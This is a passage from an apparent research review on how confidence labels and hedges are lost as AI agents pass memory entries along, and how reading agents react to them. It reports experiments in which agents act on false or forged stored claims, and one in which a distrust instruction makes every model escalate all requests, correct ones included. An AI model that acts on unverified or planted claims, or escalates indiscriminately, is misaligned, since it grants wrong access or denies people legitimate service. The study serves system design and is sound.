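An obvious remedy is to send a label along with the result, and the paper tests how much different labels preserve. The researchers had Qwen-1.5B, a small model, answer questions with the help of web search, 20 times per question. They counted the model as uncertain about a question if its answers varied widely in meaning. A second program then had to identify the uncertain cases from whatever the model handed over:

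| Handed over | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| Answer and data from the model's internal activations | 0.874 |

The number added little to what the program could tell from the answer alone, while a description in words added much more. The internal data worked best, but passing it on requires access to the writing model's internals and a reader that can use them. The test covers only one small model and measures how well a label conveys inconsistency rather than error. *LProp* (2026) describes a trade-off in which compact records lose details of the uncertainty, while detailed ones give every later step more text to process.

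### Experiments on repeated rewriting

Doubt can also disappear when a model simply rewrites a sentence, without choosing between alternatives. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested this with 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences for wording such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased each sentence. In separate tests, the models rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper reports and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

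Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and judged which expressed more certainty. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did (rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages below are rough. Random errors by the judge would add to both rises and falls in certainty, so the imbalance between the two is firmer evidence than the totals.

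| Model | Science paraphrases with changed certainty | Medical paraphrases with changed certainty | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 25.8% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 29.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 24.3% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 31.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.3% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

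The last two columns average both tasks in each field. In both fields, three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano did so only on medical text, where Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Newspaper rewrites changed certainty most often, in up to 75.3% of cases.

On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less certain. In a memory store, the entries worded as uncertain are therefore the most likely to lose that useful warning.

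Larger models weren't consistently better at preserving certainty. In newspaper rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but on medical paraphrases the two were almost equal. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of the newspaper rewrites, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it in about twice as many. On medical paraphrases, its errors were nearly always towards more certainty. A reader therefore can't assume that a rewritten claim is overstated without knowing the model and the kind of text.

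Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Most of the change in scientific text happened in the first rewrite, but medical text kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat for all the models. The medical sentences may have kept changing because they had about three times as many uncertain expressions per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more left to lose after the first rewrite.

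Nobody knows why models do this. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's beliefs about the scientific findings and the changes it made, so models don't seem to be strengthening claims because they already believe them. Randomness in word choice doesn't explain it either, because certainty changed even more often when the models always picked the most probable next word.

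Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied much longer chains with a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. This is closer to a real handoff than paraphrasing, because the instruction encourages the model to leave things out. They ran every chain 100 times.

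One chain started from a 195-word news article about library renovations, in which the researchers tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 were left at the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Hedges had a half-life of one step, meaning that half were gone after a single handoff, but this figure rests on only two hedges in one article. The article's three tracked claims, such as a councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic, vanished just as fast. Losing a hedge is misleading only if the claim survives without it, for example, if a budget that is "likely to increase" becomes one that will increase.

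In the other relevant experiment, certainty sometimes fell. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (extremely assertive), the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten averaged about 4.4. The four most hedged versions gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.29 and 2.60.

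In this experiment, strong and weak claims came to be worded with similar confidence, though the wording didn't become extremely confident. The average gap between the five more assertive texts and the five more hedged ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. If the final scores were roughly bell-shaped, the reported effect size (a Cohen's d of 0.45) means that a text from the assertive half would end up more firmly worded than one from the hedged half only about 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Such a chain would remove both the confident wording of a well-supported finding and the warning attached to a rumor. The researchers scored the texts only at every tenth step, so the experiment doesn't show how wording changes over the first few handoffs, which matter most in practice.

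### Summaries written from summaries

In both of those experiments, each rewrite started from the previous one. Many agent systems work the same way, keeping a running summary and folding new events into it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much worse this works than going back to the original record.

Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. An agent that knows nothing about a game almost always fails, while one that gets a 300-character statement of the game's rules almost always succeeds. In the basic set-up, eight agents play one life each. Each agent then writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next player, who sees nothing else from earlier lives. Liu compared this chain with three alternatives, scoring each life from 0 to 5. The results below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where the chain did worst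 relative to a single agent with full memory.

| What the player has | What the writer of the note has | Mean score, lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| The memory of having played every life | No note | 4.24 |

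The chain scored 2.59 points lower than the single agent (4.24 − 1.65). Letting the writer see the full record recovered 1.82 of those points (3.47 − 1.65), or 70%, even though the note did not get longer. The share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Switching to a new agent caused no measurable loss for GPT-6.1 Sol (last two rows).

These shares may be somewhat too high because Liu picked the games with the largest losses, some of which will have been partly bad luck. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it lost, or 61%. Most of its loss therefore came from summarizing summaries, but some remained even when the writer had the record.

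Liu measured whether notes contained the right rules, not how confident they sounded. The results still bear on confidence because they show how often mistakes pass from one note to the next. The two strongest models carried a correct fact into the next note 87% to 89% of the time. They repeated a wrong fact 49% to 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% to 20% of the time. Wrong facts were rare overall, making up 4% to 6% of the facts in late notes.

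Liu also asked GPT-6.1 Sol to sort its 300-character note into what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. This note scored 1.57, slightly below the 1.65 for an ordinary note. Asking for better labels couldn't supply evidence the writer had never seen. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Anthropic's consolidation job partly does this, since it reads past session transcripts as well as the existing store.

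### What memory products store

Kwon's experiments examined how memory products turn conversations into entries. In the main test, a user remarks that Alice has become an administrator, although she is only a viewer. Kwon gave such remarks to Mem0 and to LangMem, a memory library from the software company LangChain. Both use a language model to extract standalone facts. As a control, a third store saved every message word for word.

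Mem0 and LangMem turned every remark into a flat statement about Alice's role, and the control never did. Kwon describes this as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but the test sentences listed in the paper, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday," are casual rather than uncertain. Kwon counted an entry as laundered if it stated the claim without words such as "said", "noted" or "user:" that attribute it to someone. The control puts the speaker's role in front of every message, so it was bound to pass. The result is good evidence that the two products dropped the source of a claim, but weak evidence about whether they drop a real hedge.

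Kwon then varied the model that extracts facts for Mem0, testing four models from different developers on five remarks each. Every model stored at least four of the five claims without any sign of uncertainty. These remarks contained no real hedges either, so the result shows only that the models rarely added doubt on their own. The models differed more in how often they dropped the source. GPT-4o-mini dropped it in two of five cases, Qwen 2.5 72B in four, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B in all five.

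The test of Zep is more informative because its sentences did express doubt. Zep is a hosted memory service that stores facts as a graph and tries to reconcile new information with old. Kwon tried three kinds of wording, each with 12 invented people:

| Wording of the remark | Cases in which Zep stored a flat fact |
|---|---|
| The person is "probably" an administrator | 0 of 12 |
| Rumor has it that the person got the promotion | 11 of 12 |
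| A claim attributed to someone | 12 of 12 |

Zep apparently treated "probably" as part of the claim, but not the fact that the claim was a rumor. It also kept the original message next to the new fact, so the doubt was still in the store. An agent would have to retrieve that message to benefit from it, and ordinary search may not favor it. Kwon measured the similarity between sentences using the kind of search index that Mem0 used in these tests. "Alice is probably an admin" scored 0.91 against the same claim without "probably", about the same as a paraphrase with no hedge (0.90).

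A store can also end up with a misleading fact when the original remark was true. Kwon wrote longer sessions in which someone mentions Alice's promotion early on, followed by unrelated conversation. In some sessions, a later message says Alice has lost the role. Both products updated their entries, and an agent that handled 16 access requests with each product wrongly granted none. In the other sessions, Alice lost the role but nobody mentioned it. Both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. No attacker was involved, and neither product had misreported the conversation.

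These totals don't show that the two systems stored dates differently. Mem0 recorded that Alice became an administrator "around June 19, 2026", so a reader can at least see how old the information is. LangMem recorded that it happened "last week", without the date of the conversation. An agent that reads this entry in December would think the promotion was recent.

The hedge disappears when a model extracts the fact, so a natural remedy is to tell that model to keep it. Kwon compared a default extraction prompt with one that asked the model to preserve hedges and attributions and never turn a tentative claim into a settled one. For hearsay, the new prompt cut the rate of wrong grants from 0.45 to 0.10. The entire improvement came from the agent passing the decision to someone else more often, with that rate rising from 0.35 to 0.70. The store still contained the claim every time, and confident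 statements stayed confident, so the prompt didn't simply add doubt to everything.

The experiment by Belem and colleagues suggests that such prompts have limits. They told their models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions cut the share of newspaper rewrites with changed certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%, and that of science paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The bias towards confidence largely disappeared because rises and falls became about equally common, but about 40% of rewrites still expressed the wrong amount of certainty. Kwon's results come from a few constructed scenarios and don't show how often memory products misstate certainty in everyday use.

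### The effect of four handoffs

Rewriting can also introduce errors into the claim itself, for example by dropping the qualifier "paid accounts" or a zero from a number. Even a small risk of error at each handoff adds up, but a copied label doesn't change to reflect it.

Suppose that 73% of the claims A labels 0.9 are right when A writes them. The rate limit now takes a longer route to C. B copies it into a project summary, a consolidation job merges that summary with others, agent D turns the result into a deployment guide, and C reads the guide. That makes four handoffs. If each one keeps the claim intact 95% of the time and a damaged claim is always wrong, the chance that C receives a correct limit is

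0.73 × 0.95⁴ = 0.73 × 0.8145 ≈ 0.59

The label in the guide is still 0.9, which is 31 points too high. About 17 of those points come from A's overconfidence and 14 from the handoffs. After eight handoffs, the claim would be more likely wrong than right.

The 95% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With 99% reliability per handoff, the chance of a correct limit falls only to 70%, and with 90% it falls to 48%. The 87% to 89% survival rate that Liu measured for correct facts can't simply replace the 95%, because some of the lost facts were missing from the next note rather than wrong, and a missing limit can't mislead C. The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a damaged claim. An agent that looked up the limit in the manual could raise the chance of a correct figure well above 73%.

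If nobody checks, each agent could at least multiply the label by 0.95 before passing it on. The label would then reach C as 0.9 × 0.8145 ≈ 0.73. That is still 14 points too high, because the correction accounts for the handoffs but not for A's original overconfidence.

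## What agents do with the labels they read

The rate limit's confidence label may be far too high by the time it reaches agent C. The harm depends on how strongly C reacts to labels, since even an accurate label has no effect if the reader ignores it. The experiments below test language models as readers, mostly without special training in how to use confidence. The reader has only the stored claim in some experiments, and also has its own knowledge or evidence in others.

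### Flat claims, attributed claims and hedges

In Kwon's access-control task, the agent sees only the stored claim. Alice asks for resources that require one of four clearance levels, which from lowest to highest are viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent can grant a request, deny it or escalate it to someone else to decide. As before, Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory says she is an admin. Kwon put this false claim directly into the prompt in seven wordings, without a memory product, and measured how often five models wrongly granted access. Each figure covers 72 decisions.

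| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, attributed ("a user states") | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, with a forged "system of record" as source | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
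| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hedged and attributed ("a user thinks") | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The recurring 0.81 comes from the mix of requests Kwon generated, and doesn't mean that the agents resisted the claim 19% of the time. When Kwon tested three of the models at every level of access, they took the flat claim entirely at face value, granting everything an administrator may do and refusing only what requires an owner. Most hedges sharply reduced wrong grants, and on the two Claude models the hedges in the table removed nearly all of them.

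Kwon concludes that agents obey confident wording and ignore the source. The evidence on wording is strong, but the evidence on sources is incomplete. Agents already granted every request when they read a flat claim, so falsely attributing the claim to an authority could not raise the rate. Only attributing it to an ordinary user could have changed the result, by lowering trust, and this clearly happened only on Haiku.

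Kwon also reversed the error, so that Alice was an administrator but was listed in memory as a viewer. The results ruled out the explanation that the agents were simply inclined to grant requests. When the claim was flat, all three models in this test denied every legitimate request. When it was hedged, Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, while GPT-4o-mini still denied every request.

### Hedges that fail

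The word "reportedly" had almost no effect. Four of the five models granted access at a rate of 0.81, the same as for a flat claim, and Llama did so at 0.68. Other signs of hearsay had inconsistent effects. In a smaller test, "I heard" stopped every wrong grant by Sonnet and none by Llama. By contrast, Kwon's averages imply that "may" and "might" prevented nearly all wrong grants by all five models, including those that often acted on "probably".

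The agents' written explanations suggest that "reportedly" failed for two different reasons. In 18 of its 19 grants, Sonnet noted that the claim came from unverified memory but granted access anyway. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the problem and often restated the claim without the hedge. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, and Kwon sorted them by keyword. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better, with a wrong-grant rate of 0.05 averaged over three hearsay wordings, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's rate was still 0.41. Hearsay is also a weak point in storage, where Zep turned nearly every rumor into a flat fact.

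Hedges also worked less well on numbers. Kwon repeated the seven wordings with an expense-approval agent whose memory overstated the remaining budget. When the memory stated the figure without a hedge, each of the five models wrongly approved 38% of requests. When "probably around" preceded the figure, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen still approved 38%, Sonnet 33%, Llama 30% and Haiku 5%. Stating that nobody had reconciled the figure cut the rate to zero on four models and to 5% on Haiku.

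One explanation is that an agent can still use a hedged number. The rate limit is more like the budget than like Alice's clearance, since C has to put some figure in the configuration file. If the entry reads "probably 600 requests a minute", C may well enter 600.

### Tags and instructions

A system that can't rewrite an entry could attach a warning to it. Kwon tested a passive tag stating that the value was recorded earlier and that nobody verified it. The table shows the tag's effect on short claims and on entries that Mem0 had written, and the harm it did when the memory was correct.

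| Model | Wrong grants, short claim (0.77 without the tag) | Wrong grants, Mem0 entry (0.72 without the tag) | Correct memories needlessly escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The models that heeded the tag most on short claims heeded it least on Mem0's entries, so a developer can't conclude from one test that a model heeds tags in general. In a task where the agent only had to keep a running total, the tag had no effect. The agent kept calculating with the wrong figure, and all five later totals were wrong.

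Kwon suggests that a tag is easy to ignore because the sentence beside it still sounds certain, whereas a hedge changes the claim itself. The results for GPT-4o-mini fit this explanation. It never granted access when the claim itself included "recorded but never verified", but it ignored the tag on short claims. The two experiments used different sets of requests, so the comparison is not exact.

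Kwon also tried an instruction telling the agent that the stored value was known to be unreliable, that it must not trust the value, and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on every model. But every decision in this task depended on the stored value, so an agent that followed the instruction had to escalate everything. When Kwon repeated the test with correct memories, all five models escalated every request. If 95 of 100 stored clearances were right, the instruction would send all 100 requests to a person to prevent mistakes on the other five.

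Kwon attached the same warning to correct and incorrect memories, so the warning had no discrimination; it gave the agent no information about which memories were correct. The agent also had nothing else to consult. No wording could have done better under those conditions, because a label like this can only make an agent more or less cautious overall. The tag changed the agent's overall caution erratically, while the instruction changed it completely.

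### A second source

Kwon then gave the access agent both the memory and a directory of users' clearances. Alice was an administrator according to the memory but a viewer according to the directory. Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama all made the right decision on all 30 requests without escalating any. They also granted legitimate requests when the two sources agreed. The prompt included a warning that the memory might be unreliable and an instruction to check it, but Kwon reports that the agents followed the directory even when the memory was a plain, confident statement.

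This is the paper's most useful result for a system designer, though it is narrower than it may sound. The agents only had to follow their instructions to prefer the directory, which the prompt described as authoritative and which was always right. The test doesn't show whether they could settle a conflict between two entries of unknown quality, or notice that the directory was out of date. For agent C, the closest equivalent to the directory is the provider's current manual, not a second summary of A's note.

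As in the storage tests, Kwon used artificial scenarios, here designed so that relying on a false claim causes a visible mistake. Three of the five main models date from 2024. Kwon ran the main experiments at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most probable output. In a rerun with more randomness, the models still treated flat and hedged claims differently, but less clearly so. Sonnet wrongly granted 27% of requests above Alice's true clearance when the claim was hedged with "probably", up from zero, compared with 67% when the claim was flat.

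### Numbers and reasons in a handoff

Kwon varied words rather than numerical confidence. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) come closer to testing numbers in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*. They built chains of three agents, drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had them judge whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials in 2025. Every agent, including those that read another agent's output, received the same official evidence. Each agent returned a stance from −3 (strongly against recall) to +3 (strongly for), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short written reason.

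The first agent also saw ten social media comments, mostly in favor of recall, which moved its stance toward recall. The researchers then varied what it passed on. They converted stances to a scale from −1 to 1 and measured drift, the distance between a later agent's stance and the stance the same model reached from the official evidence alone.

| Passed to the next agent | Average drift of the later agents |
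|---|---|
| Stance and confidence | 0.021 |
| Reason | 0.067 |
| Stance, confidence and reason | 0.097 |

Dropping the reason removed almost four fifths of the drift, while dropping both numbers removed less than a third. All three drift values are small compared with one step on the original scale, which equals 0.33. The numbers may have had little influence because every handoff described the message as "for reference only" and told the reader to form its own judgment. The stance and confidence numbers were always included or dropped together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of confidence. A reason can also reveal its writer's stance and certainty, so the 0.067 does not measure the effect of the arguments alone.

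In 366 handoffs, a reader received a stance that differed from its own judgment from the evidence alone. It adopted the received stance in 58% of these cases and moved away from it in 42%, returning exactly to its own judgment in 22%. Readers adopted the stance 76% of the time when the sender was the same model and 53% of the time when it was a different model. These readers had their own judgment to return to, but Kwon's agents had no independent view of Alice's clearance. Agent C is in the same position as Kwon's agents unless it has a manual or some test results to compare with the entry.

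*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning influences debating agents more than bare answers do. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma 4 E4B. This makes an earlier finding in *CRAwDAD* (2025) harder to interpret. Two debating models changed their answers more often when the opponent was more confident, but a confident opponent may also write more persuasive arguments, and the study could not separate the two effects.

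Bad reasons can also influence readers. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a work conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. A lone dissenter had little influence when it only stated its claim, and much more when it also described a plausible method. Adding statistics increased its influence further, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. One impossible statistic was a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. When the models had to review the statistics in that claim on its own, they nearly always spotted the flaw.

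Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for, and measured reliance on the dissenter from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter). The checklist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance by 0.45 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.30 when they were valid. They call this blanket skepticism, and it resembles the effect of Kwon's distrust instruction. GPT-5.4 did better in their tests, with reliance falling by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. However, writing such a checklist requires knowing the flaws in advance.

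### Advice with a stated accuracy

A confidence label is like advice from someone with a known success rate. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how models weigh such advice. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it which option another model had chosen and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%, and let it answer again. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely.

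The ideal response follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the reader's confidence in its own answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, and its mistakes are independent of the reader's, the reader's confidence should become

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

This is below one half exactly when p is less than r, so a rational reader switches only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. Gemma did change its answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but it switched far too readily:

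| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which a rational reader switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than guessing, yet Gemma usually followed it when its own confidence was below 0.77. Some of this was noise, because the test hid Gemma's first answer and Gemma sometimes changed it without any advice.

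On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice raised it only about 1.1 times as much. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The reader's confidence should fall to 63% (0.24 / 0.38), and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to 37%, it would switch.

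Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched answers after opposing advice in 39% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. This resistance disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. An agent may therefore keep its own earlier notes when something contradicts them, but easily give up another agent's.

GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed both patterns. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to its answers when they were visible, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. The confidence figures come from token probabilities, not stated ratings, and Kumaran later found that the two are not interchangeable. This affects the measurement of the reader's confidence, but not the finding that readers respond to an adviser's stated accuracy.

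### Whether newer models agree

Most later work supports two of these findings, that a stated track record matters and that models favor their own answers. Batra and colleagues described a disagreeing agent to models as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model adopted the agent's answer by 1.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 on Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7 on Gemma 4 E4B. Changing the agent from a member of the public to a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description.

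When Batra and colleagues relabeled another agent's text as the reading model's own earlier answer, the odds in its favor doubled on Qwen and more than doubled on the other two models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for the excessive reaction to disagreement. They gave models a proposed answer to a problem and compared the odds of that answer before and after. Roughly,

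log(odds after) = w × log(odds before) + effect of the message

A rational reader has w = 1, so it keeps its earlier opinion at full weight and adds the new evidence. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65. With w = 0.5, a reader that considered its own answer nine times as likely as the alternative would treat it as only three times as likely before counting the new message. This would give opposing advice too much influence and partly cancel the effect of agreeing advice, the asymmetry Kumaran and colleagues found.

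The weight was even lower when the answer came from a tool instead of a user. Many agents fetch stored memories with a tool, so they may also find those entries more persuasive, though Kawada and Kellis did not test memory stores. They also found that models adopted a wrong answer less often after "I believe the answer is" than after "my calculator showed", and hedged reports usually fell in between. This qualifies Kwon's claim that the source makes no difference, since a stated source can matter when the reader has some knowledge of its own and a flat claim does not already settle the decision.

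Another recent study found that models barely responded to stated accuracy. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven open models either answer a question themselves or use an expert's answer. When using the expert carried no penalty, raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual change ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

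Six of the seven models could always repeat the expert's accuracy correctly, but the models struggled to combine it with other figures. Given probabilities and costs, they chose the option with the higher expected score 59% to 69% of the time. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83% and 99.7%.

These results may differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues because Gemma saw the adviser's answer before deciding, whereas these models had to decide whether to ask for an answer they had not seen. If so, a number might affect how an agent treats a claim it has already seen, but not whether it looks for a better one. The models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

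Agents that react more strongly to confidence don't necessarily make better decisions. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into models' own reasoning just before they chose between answering and calling a tool. Doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across nine models and two tasks. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, 2 points more than random changes would have. A first-person thought is not a label from another agent, but the result is a reason not to judge a label only by how much it changes behavior.

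### What a designer can assume

Wording is the signal most likely to change what an agent does. An agent will probably treat an unhedged entry as true if it has nothing to compare the entry with, and will probably be more cautious about a claim worded as possible. It is less reliably cautious about hearsay and about numbers it needs for its next step. "The limit may be 600 requests a minute; nobody has checked it" is therefore a better warning than "Reportedly, 600 requests a minute".

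Developers should test an "unverified" tag with the model, task and entry format they will actually use, on correct memories as well as wrong ones. If the agent must not act on an unverified entry, the software should enforce that rule, since an agent may read the tag and act on the entry anyway.

A designer shouldn't assume that agents treat a numerical label as a probability. Agents can respond to an adviser's stated accuracy, but often by the wrong amount. None of these experiments varied only the number attached to a stored memory, so we don't yet know whether C would act differently on "confidence 0.6" and "confidence 0.9". Training may help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to use one another's confidence scores. Without such training, it is safer for software to do the calculation and give the agent the result.

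Reasons influence the reading agent more than numbers do, and they can give it something to check. For example, "The manual gives 600 for paid accounts" points C to a page it can open. But a detailed reason will probably make C trust the entry more even if C never opens the manual, so a designer can't treat the added trust as evidence that the entry is right.

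## Discounting a label by the writer's track record

If agent C knows how A's earlier labels turned out, it can replace the 0.9 with a figure that fits A's record. To do this, C needs a sample of A's past entries that someone has checked, each with its original label and whether it was right. The corrected figure is often much lower than the stated one and may be close to A's average accuracy.

### The label as evidence

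Suppose someone has audited 200 of A's entries.

| | Labeled 0.9 or higher | Labeled lower | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Share right | 73% | 57% | 70% |

If C disregards the label, it should give any entry of A's a 70% chance of being right. This is the base rate, and expressed as odds it is 140 to 60, or 2.33. A high label should raise that estimate only if A puts high labels on right entries more often than on wrong ones. A gave them to 86% of its right entries (120/140) and 75% of its wrong ones (45/60). The ratio of these two shares is the label's likelihood ratio, 1.14. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

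posterior odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio = 2.33 × 1.14 = 2.67

Odds of 2.67 correspond to a probability of 2.67/3.67, or 73%, so a high label from A raises C's estimate by three percentage points. A low label is more informative, since its likelihood ratio of 0.57 lowers the estimate to 57%, but only 35 of the 200 entries have one.

C could also read the 73% straight from the table. The longer calculation is useful when the base rate changes but A's labeling habits don't. If A moves to a harder subject, where only half of its entries are right, the base-rate odds are 1 and an entry labeled high has a 53% chance of being right.

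The 0.9 is A's conclusion and doesn't measure how often A reaches the same conclusion when it is wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as odds of 9 to 1 and multiply the base-rate odds by 9, which gives 95%. A high label would justify even 90% only if no more than about 13 of the 60 wrong entries had one, instead of 45.

These figures also have sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from about 65% to 79%. If A's labels were unrelated to accuracy, a gap as large as the one between 73% and 57% would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An audit of 200 entries therefore measures A's overall accuracy fairly well but gives only weak evidence that A's labels contain any information.

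### Recalibrating the whole scale

The table treats 0.9 and 0.99 alike. Recalibration methods turn each stated confidence into a corrected one, using the same kind of audited data.

Binning, the simplest method, groups similar labels and replaces each label with the share of correct entries in its group. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error, but every bin needs its own data. If a bin holds 20 audited entries and the true accuracy is 70%, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 points.

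Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of c/(1 − c) for a confidence c:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

The slope a sets how much differences between labels count, and b moves all the labels up or down. If A's high labels were all 0.9 and its low ones all 0.7, the fit would be a = 0.51 and b = −0.15. The curve would turn a label of 0.8 into 64% and a label of 0.99 into 90%, although the audit contained neither. Platt scaling can therefore work with little data, but its figure for 0.99 is an extrapolation. A label of 1.0, the default in AMFS, has infinite log-odds, so software must first replace it with something like 0.99.

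Isotonic regression fits a step function and assumes only that accuracy never falls as the label rises. It can capture irregular errors that Platt's curve would miss, but with little data it may fit steps to chance patterns.

Temperature scaling, a popular shortcut, is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. It can pull a label of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5, so it can't correct the labels of a confident writer that is usually wrong.

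Zhao and colleagues tried all four methods on the stated confidence of two small models. They fitted each correction on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| Correction | Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B on NQOpen | Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B on NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
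| Binning | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.033 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |

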